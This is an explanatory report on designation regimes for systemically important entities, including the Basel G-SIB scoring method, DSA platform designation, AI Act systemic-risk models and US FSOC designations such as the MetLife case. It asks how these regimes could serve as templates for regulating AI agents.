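# Bank, platform and AI model designation rules as templates for regulating AI agents

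## What does it mean to designate something as systemically important?

A designation regime is a rule under which a public authority names particular firms, services or products, which then have duties that their competitors do not. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital. The European Commission designates very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds obligations for providers of some general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. Whether a similar rule could cover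 them depends on what designation is for and on how designees are chosen under these three regimes.

The case for designating a firm as systemically important starts with the harm its failure would do to others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its rulebook in force since 2021, argues that a bank can rationally make choices that are bad for the financial system because it does not count the losses its collapse would cause others, which economists call a negative externality. The Committee also argues that if markets expect the government to rescue a bank that is too big to fail, they discipline it less, so the bank takes more risk and becomes more likely to fail. Taxpayers may then pay for the rescue. The people harmed had no say in the bank's decisions, and many of them live in other countries, so the Committee wanted a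 global minimum standard.

EU legislators applied similar reasoning to online services. Under Recital 76 of the Digital Services Act, the largest services bear the "highest standard of due diligence obligations, proportionate to their societal impact", because the risks from a service that reaches a significant share of the population may have a disproportionate effect.

That explains why a few entities need close supervision. Everyone else escapes it mostly because supervising them would burden companies and regulators too much for the benefit. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the practical reasons for a cut-off. It can spare small companies a disproportionate burden, give everyone a clear line, and let enforcers concentrate on the likeliest sources of harm. The legislature has only decided that looking below the line is not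 worth the effort, and the paper cautions that an AI model there may still be able to do systemic damage.

### Importance and riskiness

Systemic importance is the damage that one entity's failure or misconduct would do to a whole system. It differs from riskiness, which is the chance that the failure happens. The Basel Committee measures systemic importance as a system-wide "loss given default" and deliberately leaves out the chance of failure, or "probability of default".

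Suppose a giant bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the world economy €1 trillion. A small lender has a one-in-twenty chance of failing, at a cost of €1 billion. The Committee's method is designed to identify the giant bank, because its failure would cost far more, even though the small lender is fifty times as likely to fail.

A bank therefore cannot get off the list by being prudent. Even when supervisors depart from the calculated result, the Committee's principles let them consider only the impact of a failure, not its likelihood. The extra capital is meant to make failure less likely, while separate rules on winding up failed banks are meant to limit the damage. There is good reason to leave likelihood out of the listing decision. If safety were a ground for release, a bank could drop the extra capital as soon as that capital had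 made it safe.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 52 also lets the provider of a highly capable model argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Hacker and colleagues suggest that near-perfect guardrails could be one such characteristic. The Basel Committee would not accept the equivalent argument from a bank.

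### Systemic risk in three bodies of law

The idea of systemic risk grew out of banking. As Hacker and colleagues recount, it gained prominence after the Great Depression, when the failures of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Economists formalized it in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Lamfalussy Report brought it into policy in 1990. A 1998 EU directive then tried to reduce systemic risk in payment and securities settlement systems. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz put more weight on the mechanism, in which one event starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

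EU financial law stays close to this tradition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. A 2019 rewording made clear that this can mean the economy of a single member state. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) builds on the same concept, defining an institution as systemically important if its "failure or malfunction" could lead to systemic risk. Under the 2010 regulation, all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree", so someone has to decide how important an institution must be before extra duties apply.

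The Digital Services Act has no definition of systemic risk at all. Article 34 instead gives a list of harms that very large services must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being.

Under the Act, these risks may stem from the "design or functioning" of a service, so a platform that works exactly as its engineers intended can create systemic risk. The law on banks, by contrast, is mainly concerned with failure. Critics surveyed by Hacker and colleagues complain that a list without a core definition invites political pressure and bargaining by the platforms. They also ask whether the "system" is the whole platform, its recommendation algorithm or the delivery of its advertisements.

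The AI Act starts from what a model can do. Its definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, has three main elements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, into the products that other companies build on the model.

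Hacker and colleagues consider that last clause a conceptual error. On the reading they find most convincing, though not the one they would prefer, a risk counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. A danger that is equally high in both does not count, however high it is. Because the standard depends on which models are most advanced, a model can also fall out of the category when a competitor releases a better one, even if people use the older model just as before.

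An ageing language model that thousands of employers use, through various vendors, to sort job applications might discriminate against some applicants. If the same discrimination arose from the design of a very large platform, the DSA's list would cover it, however advanced the platform was. It is doubtful that Article 3(65) of the AI Act covers the model's discrimination, because the fault is not specific to the most advanced models. Article 51 might still bring the model within the rules, since it allows the European Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the high-impact group. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act also include "other models that have an equivalent impact". But it is unclear how far this wording can extend designation while the definition of systemic risk remains tied to advanced capabilities.

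### Four ways to draw the line

However a legislature defines systemic risk, it needs a procedure for deciding, from facts about a company or product, whether to designate it. Existing regimes use combinations of four basic designs.

The simplest designation rule is a single threshold, in which the law sets a cut-off for one indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for importance. The European Commission, for example, designates services as very large if they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can tell when it is approaching the cut-off, and an authority needs little evidence to apply it. However, the rule ignores everything except the indicator. A service with few users is not designated even if its function is critical, and two nearly identical services are treated very differently if they fall on either side of the cut-off.

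A weighted score takes in several indicators. The authority multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …

The cut-off then applies to the total. Regulators score global banks this way, and the Basel Committee defends the method as covering many dimensions of importance while remaining relatively simple, and as more robust than methods that rely on a few indicators. Because the indicators are added together, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. That is sensible if each quantity contributes to the damage independently, but less sensible if harm requires several of them together, as when a system must be both unsupervised and connected to something important before it can hurt anyone.

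With an open list of criteria, the law sets out what the authority should consider, and the authority reaches an overall judgment without a formula. Annex XIII of the AI Act is such a list. According to Recital 111, its criteria include the number of users, a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. This design handles unforeseen cases best, but its decisions are the hardest for outsiders to predict, and the authority has to build and defend each case.

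A presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company. Once a measured fact is present, the law treats the company as covered unless it proves otherwise. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the provider may then submit arguments against classification. A company can therefore cross the threshold and still avoid designation, which it could not do under a plain threshold. This makes a presumption attractive when the available number is a rough proxy. Recital 111 describes computation as one of several "relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

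### AI agents and the dimensions of agency

Each of these designs requires some idea of what it is selecting, and for AI agents that idea is still imprecise. The European Commission, in its published answers on the AI Act, notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. It finds broad agreement that an agent, at minimum, takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment, for example by calling another program. Agents have no category of their own, but an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an "AI system", so the existing rules for both apply to it.

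Researchers now mostly describe degrees of agency instead of looking for a sharp boundary. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: reaching a goal without instructions on how to do so, affecting the world without a human in between, behaving as though pursuing an objective, and making decisions that build on one another over a long period. In the paper's example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopted the same four characteristics.

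Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, though people often treat them as the same thing. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. But they act only inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them, so in the paper's terms they have no agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5.

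Autonomy is the capacity to act without direction or control. Its scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings. It depends on both how much control the agent has and how consequential its environment is, so an agent with slight influence over physical objects can rank the same as one that completely controls a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to plans with many subgoals that the agent must balance and order. Generality is the breadth of tasks and fields in which the agent can work.

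The efficacy scale's middle category covers environments that an agent can influence only through human intermediaries, and its top category covers tangible objects. Software that transfers money or deletes a database with no human in between doesn't fit either category very well, and companies are building agents to take this sort of action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

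They then rated four systems, all of them old by current standards:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four systems but less generality than a chatbot that cannot act without a person. AlphaGo matches Claude in autonomy but can affect only a game of Go. Which of these systems is "more of an agent" overall depends on how much weight someone gives each dimension.

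A law has to make that decision, because companies need to know whether they are covered. A threshold of 3 on autonomy alone would cover the Go program but not ChatGPT-3.5, while the same threshold on generality would cover both chatbots but not Waymo. Adding up the four ratings puts Waymo first with 14 points and Claude second with 13, but if generality counts three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Adding the ratings is itself questionable because the levels are ranks, so a step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as a step from 3 to 4.

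The ratings are also unstable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or a new deployment can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same, and they recommend reappraising the profile regularly for each deployment. A bank's balance sheet also changes, but rarely because a customer has altered how the bank operates.

Finally, an agent can have a high degree of agency without being systemically important. The four scales describe what one agent can do, and they do not directly measure how many copies are running or how many people depend on them. They also combine damage and likelihood, which the Basel Committee kept separate. Efficacy mainly affects how much harm an agent could cause, while autonomy at least partly affects how likely the harm is, since nobody is there to catch an unwatched agent's mistakes.

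## How does the Basel Committee score a bank's systemic importance?

Every year the world's largest banks report 13 figures about their business to their national supervisors, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision combines each bank's figures into a single score. A bank that scores above 130 joins the Financial Stability Board's list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), though supervisors may make rare exceptions. A high enough score brings a higher capital requirement. Chapter SCO40 of the Committee's rulebook, the Basel Framework, sets out the calculation. The Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the method in October, so parts of it may change.

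### Why the Committee chose indicators

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision considered and rejected using a statistical model to estimate how much each bank adds to systemic risk, for instance from the way bank shares fall together in bad times. The Committee explained in its 2013 standard that such models were at a very early stage and that their results might not be robust. The models might also miss some of the ways in which a bank matters, including some that are hard to quantify.

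A score made from indicators is cruder, but outsiders can check it. The Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and the banks' figures, so a bank can work out roughly what a merger or a sale would do to its score. (A bank that wants to manage its score can use the same information.)

However, the score does not estimate how much damage a bank would do if it failed, and nothing in SCO40 shows that a bank scoring 300 would do twice as much harm as one scoring 150. The Committee weights its five categories equally and does not derive the weights from past failures or anything else. It acknowledged in 2013 that no approach would measure importance perfectly across all banks.

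### Why the score leaves out the chance of failure

The Committee could leave riskiness out of the score because other rules already deal with it. Ordinary capital requirements apply to every internationally active bank and depend on that bank's own exposures. In the Committee's view, those requirements do not fully address the harm a bank can do to others, and the G-SIB score measures the size of that remaining problem for each bank. A score for AI agents could leave out the likelihood of harm for the same reason only if other rules already dealt with it.

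None of the 13 indicators measures how much capital a bank has, how many of its borrowers are in arrears or how quickly its depositors could leave. But the indicators don't fully separate the impact of a bank's failure from its likelihood. One counts assets that have no observable market price. These are included because a bank with many of them is harder to wind up, but such a bank may also be more likely to suffer a sudden loss. Short-term borrowing from other institutions also affects both likelihood and impact, because a bank that depends on it can fail quickly and can hurt others by selling assets in a hurry. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asked in 2017 for views on an indicator for this kind of funding, but none of the current 13 measures it.

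### The sample

Each bank's score depends on how it compares with a sample that stands in for the global banking sector. Banks enter the sample in three ways:

- they are among the 75 largest in the world by total exposures;
- they were G-SIBs the year before, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave them out;
- a national supervisor adds them.

Every bank in the sample must submit all 13 figures. Under SCO40, any bank with exposures above €200 billion must also publish them. That threshold may rise, and setting it at €350 billion would cut the pool of additional reporting banks by 60%, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

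The figures cover the whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries. Six of the indicators also include any insurance companies the group owns. Countries differ on whether a bank's regulatory accounts include its insurers, so without this rule two similar groups could get different scores.

Banks convert their figures into euros at exchange rates that the Committee publishes. The figures are months old when the list comes out. The FSB (2025) used data from the end of 2024 for its November 2025 list, although Japanese and Indian banks reported their position on 31 March 2025.

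### Five categories and 13 indicators

Three of the five categories (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) follow a 2009 report by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board. The Committee added cross-border activity because it was looking for globally important banks, and complexity because a complex bank is harder to wind up.

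| Category (20% each) | Indicator | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | Loans, other assets and commitments, with no adjustment for how risky they are |
| Cross-border activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | What parties in other countries owe the bank |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% | What the bank owes to parties in other countries |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | 6.67% | What other financial institutions owe the bank |
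| | Intra-financial system liabilities | 6.67% | What the bank owes to other financial institutions |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | Securities, such as bonds and shares, that the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | Securities that the bank looks after for clients |
| | Payments activity | 6.67% | Payments that the bank makes for itself and its clients |
| | Underwritten transactions | 3.33% | New shares and bonds that the bank helps others to issue |
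| | Trading volume | 3.33% | Existing securities that the bank buys and sells |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | The face value of derivative contracts made privately, away from an exchange |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | Assets with no observable market price |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | Securities the bank may sell, apart from the safest and most easily sold |

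The Committee gives a separate argument for each category. Size matters because other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business, and its collapse is more likely to damage confidence in the whole system. When a bank operates across borders, its losses reach more countries and the authorities find it harder to coordinate. Interconnectedness matters because financial institutions owe each other money under a network of contracts, so distress at one can spread to others. Complexity makes winding up a bank slower and more expensive.

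The name "substitutability" is confusing because a bank scores high when it is hard to replace. If a bank that handles a large share of the world's payments fails, it leaves a gap in the service, and its customers may struggle to find another provider.

Trading volume, the newest indicator, was added in the 2018 revision. It has the same weight as underwriting, and the two together count for as much as payments alone. The Committee treats underwriting and trading as parts of one function. Underwriting helps companies sell new securities, and trading helps investors sell the ones they already own.

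All 13 indicators are amounts rather than ratios. (An earlier version included a wholesale funding ratio, which the Committee replaced with securities outstanding.) A bank twice as large as another with the same mix of business will have twice the amount on every indicator and, leaving aside the cap on substitutability, twice the score. Size therefore affects the whole score, although the size category officially counts for 20% of it.

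### From amounts to a score

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample, then multiplies by 10,000:

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures has a size score of 300.

The Committee then averages the indicator scores within each category. For substitutability, it uses the unequal weights and caps the category score at 500. The bank's overall score is the simple average of its five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole number.

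Take an invented bank that scores 300 for size, 230 for cross-border activity, 180 for interconnectedness and 120 for complexity. It is also a major provider of custody and payment services, with 12% of the sample total in each, so it scores 1,200 on both of those indicators. It scores 300 for underwriting and 300 for trading. Custody and payments each make up a third of the substitutability category, while underwriting and trading each make up a sixth:

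(1,200 ÷ 3) + (1,200 ÷ 3) + (300 ÷ 6) + (300 ÷ 6) = 400 + 400 + 50 + 50 = 900

The cap reduces this 900 to 500.

| Category | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 230 | 230 |
| Interconnectedness | 180 | 180 |
| Substitutability | 900 | 500 |
| Complexity | 120 | 120 |
| **Overall score (average)** | **346** | **266** |

Designation begins at the cut-off score of 130, and the Committee sorts designated banks into buckets 100 points wide. The first bucket runs from 130 to 229, the second from 230 to 329 and the third from 330 to 429. The invented bank's score of 266 puts it in the second bucket, but without the cap it would be in the third.

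With buckets, regulators don't have to argue over every point, but capital requirements rise in steps. A bank's score can rise from 230 to 329 without changing its capital requirement, and one more point moves it into the next bucket. The Committee keeps an empty bucket at the top, with a higher requirement, to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If a bank does reach that bucket, the Committee will add another above it.

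### The cap on substitutability

The cap dates from 2013. When the Committee tried its method on three years of data, it found that substitutability had a larger effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. Equal weights do not give categories equal influence if some activities are more concentrated than others. A bank can have 12% of the custody business much more easily than 12% of all bank lending, so a category that includes custody can dominate the bank's total score.

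The Basel Committee's explanation of what it had intended is not evidence that the failure of a dominant payments bank would do less harm than the uncapped score implied. The Committee proposed removing the cap on the category's score in 2017, but kept it in the 2018 revision and promised to look for another way to measure the category. In 2021 that search was still on its list of work to do.

When a bank is above the cap, changes in its business may not affect its overall score. If the invented bank sold its entire custody business, its substitutability score would fall from 900 to the cap of 500, and its overall score would still be 266. Doubling the custody business wouldn't change the overall score either. The Committee's incentive for banks to become less systemically important therefore doesn't work for the services in which this bank is hardest to replace.

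Because substitutability is one of five categories, the cap also limits its contribution to the overall score to 100 points, which is below the cut-off. A company that handled all the world's payments and custody, but had no other business that counted, would score 100 and could be put on the list only through supervisors' judgment. This matters for adapting the method to AI agents, since an agent might be important for only one reason, such as being the only one that a payment network relies on.

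*Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that JP Morgan and Citi would both have faced higher capital requirements without the cap.

### Scores are shares

Each indicator is a bank's share of the sample total. If the banks in the sample have total exposures of €100 trillion and one bank has €3 trillion of that, its size score is 300. A bank's score therefore changes only if its business grows faster or slower than the other banks'.

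| What happens | Bank's exposures | Sample total | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €3.0 trillion | €100.0 trillion | 300 |
| All banks grow by 10% | €3.3 trillion | €110.0 trillion | 300 |
| Only this bank grows by 10% | €3.3 trillion | €100.3 trillion | 329 |
| All the others grow by 10% | €3.0 trillion | €109.7 trillion | 273 |

If every bank doubled in size, a failure might do far more damage to the economy, but no bank's score would change. A share-based score for AI agents would have the same flaw. If every company's agents handled twice as many transactions as the year before, no company would be closer to the cut-off.

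The Basel Committee originally planned to keep the totals fixed for three years, to give banks a steady target if they wanted to reduce their scores. It dropped the plan in 2013 because it could not find a practical way to cancel out changes in exchange rates. It also worried that scores would jump whenever it updated the totals, even for banks that had done nothing. The totals now change every year, but the Committee has kept the cut-off and bucket boundaries it set using data from the end of 2012. In effect, a bank becomes a G-SIB when its average share across the five categories exceeds about 1.3%, however big the banking sector is.

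A bank's score therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. The Basel Committee noted in a 2024 consultation that when some banks artificially lower their scores, other banks' scores rise.

A bank's score also depends on which other banks are in the sample. In an imaginary sector of 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and be a G-SIB, but with 80 identical banks, each would score 125 and none would be. Real scores are much less sensitive to the choice of sample, because a bank near the bottom adds little to the totals. But a regulator of AI agents would have to decide whose agents to include in the total before it could score anyone, and in a young market, that decision could change the results considerably.

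### The list of November 2026

The Financial Stability Board's latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). The outlet's Chinese-language report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), names every bank in the upper buckets and some in the first.

| Bucket | Scores | Number of banks | Banks |
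|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 1 | JP Morgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 5 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 7 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 16 | Among them Bank of Communications, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), Morgan Stanley, Standard Chartered and Wells Fargo |

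The ranges are those that follow from the scores alone; supervisors' judgment can put a bank in a different bucket.

Only two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas rose from the second to the third (a 2% capital surcharge) and MUFG fell from the second to the first (1%), as Walker reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026). The Financial Stability Board attributed the moves mainly to changes in the scale and structure of the banks' business. Complexity had the largest effect on scores, as it had the year before, when ICBC became the first Chinese bank to reach the third bucket.

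The same 29 banks were on the list in 2023, 2024 and 2025, though some moved between buckets.

The balance between countries has shifted more than the membership. Mok (2026) reports in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* that Chinese banks' combined scores passed those of US banks for the first time, as US scores fell in size and substitutability. Since the scores are shares, US banks may have scored lower on size because they grew more slowly than the rest of the sample, not because they shrank.

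## When may bank supervisors depart from the score?

Supervisors can designate a bank as a G-SIB even if its score is below the cut-off, and they can place a G-SIB in a higher or lower bucket than its score indicates. The Basel rules allow this as a correction to the formula, under strict conditions. In the United States, a council of regulators decides which non-bank financial companies are systemically important without calculating a score. The insurer MetLife sued the council over its designation and won.

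### What supervisors may consider

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lays down four principles for judgment:

- Supervisors should override the score only in exceptional cases, which the Committee expects to be rare.
- They should consider how much damage a bank's failure would do, and ignore how likely it is to fail.
- They should give no credit for the quality of a country's rules on winding up failed banks.
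- They should rely on well-documented, verifiable information, both quantitative and qualitative.

Supervisors must ignore the rules on winding up banks, even though a bank that the authorities can close in an orderly way will do less damage. SCO40 gives no reason for this. One possible reason is that if those rules counted, supervisors would have to grade each other's laws, and every government would want a high grade for its own. National supervisors can still act on concerns about winding up a bank outside the listing process, for example by demanding extra capital from a G-SIB that has no credible plan for its own failure.

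Supervisors can justify a departure from the score using what the Committee calls ancillary indicators. Banks report these figures along with the 13 that make up the score, but they carry no weight in the formula. Ancillary indicators have included the number of countries in which a bank operates and the amount of its retail funding. Supervisors can also use information that is hard to quantify. The Committee's example is a major restructuring of a bank's operations.

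### From data to decision

Judgment enters only after the Committee has calculated the scores. The process has five steps:

1. Supervisors collect the data and add their own comments on each bank in the sample.
2. The Committee applies the formula mechanically and sorts the banks into buckets.
3. The relevant authorities, mainly a bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of countries where it does business, propose adjustments.
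4. The Committee makes recommendations to the Financial Stability Board.
5. The Board and national authorities make the final decisions, in consultation with the Committee.

Anyone who wants a different result must argue against a score that has already been calculated. The change must also make a practical difference. A proposal to treat a bank with a score of 250 as if it had 290 would fail this test, because both scores are in the second bucket. An authority that is not the bank's home supervisor must consider the views of the home supervisor and the main host supervisors.

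How strong the argument has to be depends on who makes it:

| Who proposes the change | For a lighter requirement | For a heavier requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's home supervisor | Stronger justification | Ordinary justification |
| Any other authority | Ordinary justification | Stronger proof and documentation |

The Committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards. A home supervisor that wants its bank to hold more capital is going beyond the minimum, which any country may do. If it wants the bank to hold less, it is asking every other country to accept an exception. A foreign authority that asks for more wants to hold another country's bank to a standard above the common one.

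The rule also makes it harder for a government to protect its largest bank, or for its neighbours to burden a competitor, although the Committee does not mention these motives. The same motives would arise if several countries kept a joint list of AI agents, since a few countries are home to most of the leading developers.

### How often supervisors use their judgment

The published buckets reflect supervisors' judgment, according to the Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. But the FSB's 2025 notice doesn't show which banks supervisors placed by judgment, or how many. Outsiders can compare the scores on the Committee's dashboard with the buckets on the FSB's list, but they could not learn from a mismatch why supervisors had departed from the score.

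The Basel Committee reported that 27 of the 29 banks on the first list, in 2011, were there because of their scores and that home supervisors had added the other two.

Supervisors almost certainly went beyond the formula in a more recent case. UBS took over Credit Suisse in June 2023, but the list published that November used data from the end of 2022, when they were still separate banks. The Basel Committee's sample for 2022 includes both, and the formula alone would have scored them separately. Yet Credit Suisse was missing from the November list, and UBS had moved up from the first bucket to the second.

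### The European Banking Union

The most systematic departure from the score benefits banks in the European Banking Union, whose members share a system for supervising large banks and winding up failed ones. The ordinary method counts a French bank's loan to an Italian company as cross-border business, just like a loan to a Brazilian company, but it counts a Californian bank's loan to a Texan company as domestic. SCO40 allowed for this treatment to be reconsidered through a review of changes in the Banking Union, separate from the regular three-year review.

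In May 2022 the Committee agreed to calculate a second score for G-SIBs with headquarters in the Banking Union. It works out how far a bank's score would fall if business within the union counted as domestic, and then recognizes 66% of that reduction:

adjusted score = ordinary score − 0.66 × (ordinary score − score with union business as domestic)

Suppose a bank has an ordinary score of 345, which would fall to 315 if its business within the union were domestic. Subtracting 66% of the 30-point difference, or about 20 points, gives an adjusted score of 325. This moves the bank from the third bucket to the second and lowers its capital surcharge from 2% to 1.5%.

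The agreement can lower a bank's bucket but cannot take it off the list, and it does not change the scores or buckets of banks outside the Banking Union. Seven of the 29 current G-SIBs are headquartered in the Banking Union, so the agreement can affect at most seven placements. BNP Paribas moved down from the third bucket to the second in November 2022, on the first list after the agreement. It is now back in the third, as Walker reported in November 2026.

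The Committee introduced the adjustment as a use of supervisory judgment, but it fits the four principles poorly. Judgment is supposed to be exceptional, and the adjustment applies every year to a whole group of banks. The principles also forbid giving credit for the quality of the rules on failed banks. The adjustment comes close to doing this, because the main reason to treat the Banking Union as one country is that it has common arrangements for supervising banks and winding them up. A common authority should make it easier to deal with a failed bank's foreign business, which is a good argument for the adjustment. But the 66% figure looks like a compromise between governments rather than a measurement of that benefit.

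### Designation without a score

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. The Council can place a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which then sets special standards for it.

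The statutory test is broad. According to the Council's latest proposal in the Federal Register (2026), a company qualifies if its "material financial distress" could threaten the financial stability of the United States. It also qualifies if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could do so. At least two-thirds of the Council's voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. The Act sets no weights or cut-off for these criteria.

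The Council's original 2012 guidance selected companies for closer study if they had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. The Council then used its judgment to decide whether to designate a company. It designated four: AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

### Why MetLife won

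MetLife sued over its designation, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck it down. She gave three main reasons in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

The Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. In 2012 it said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. When it assessed MetLife, it assumed the company was already in distress and considered only what would happen next. The Basel Committee makes the same assumption about every bank it scores, but says so openly. An American agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change.

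The judge also found that the Council had not shown how MetLife's distress would cause the damage it feared. The Council had added up other companies' exposures to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose or how those losses would destabilize the market. A large exposure may produce a small loss, for instance if the lender holds good collateral.

Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Judge Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided whether to regulate power plants.

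The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under the first Trump administration. By then the Council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had sold much of its business. It released Prudential, the last designated company, in October 2018.

### The Council keeps changing its guidance

The statutory test has stayed the same since 2010, but the Council has replaced its guidance twice and proposed to do so again.

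| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to regulate risky activities before designating companies | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assesses the likelihood of distress | Yes, as the court read it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requires a cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

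Under an activities-based approach, regulators address a risky practice at every company that engages in it. The Council would designate a single company only if that did not work. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, points out that the proposed cost-benefit analysis and assessment of likelihood are consistent with the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling.

The latest proposal also goes beyond 2019 in some respects. The Council would consider whether financial regulation holds back economic growth and so creates a risk to stability. It would ask existing regulators to reply in writing to its concerns by a deadline. After a preliminary study of a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, giving the company a chance to avoid designation.

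These changes would lengthen and narrow the path to designation, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. The Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to publish them, the U.S. Treasury announced. They were not yet final in mid-July, when members heard a summary of the public comments, according to the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council did not vote on them at its September meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a published account.

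The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general (CIGFO), found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter so that the committee meets only when a company is under in-depth review.

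The audit doesn't show whether the Council found no dangerous companies or had made designation too difficult to attempt. The stricter tests in the 2019 guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because the audit also covers time under the 2023 guidance. But the 2023 guidance had been in force for only about eight months when the audit period ended, which is too short to show what a more permissive approach would do.

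### How much discretion is worth having

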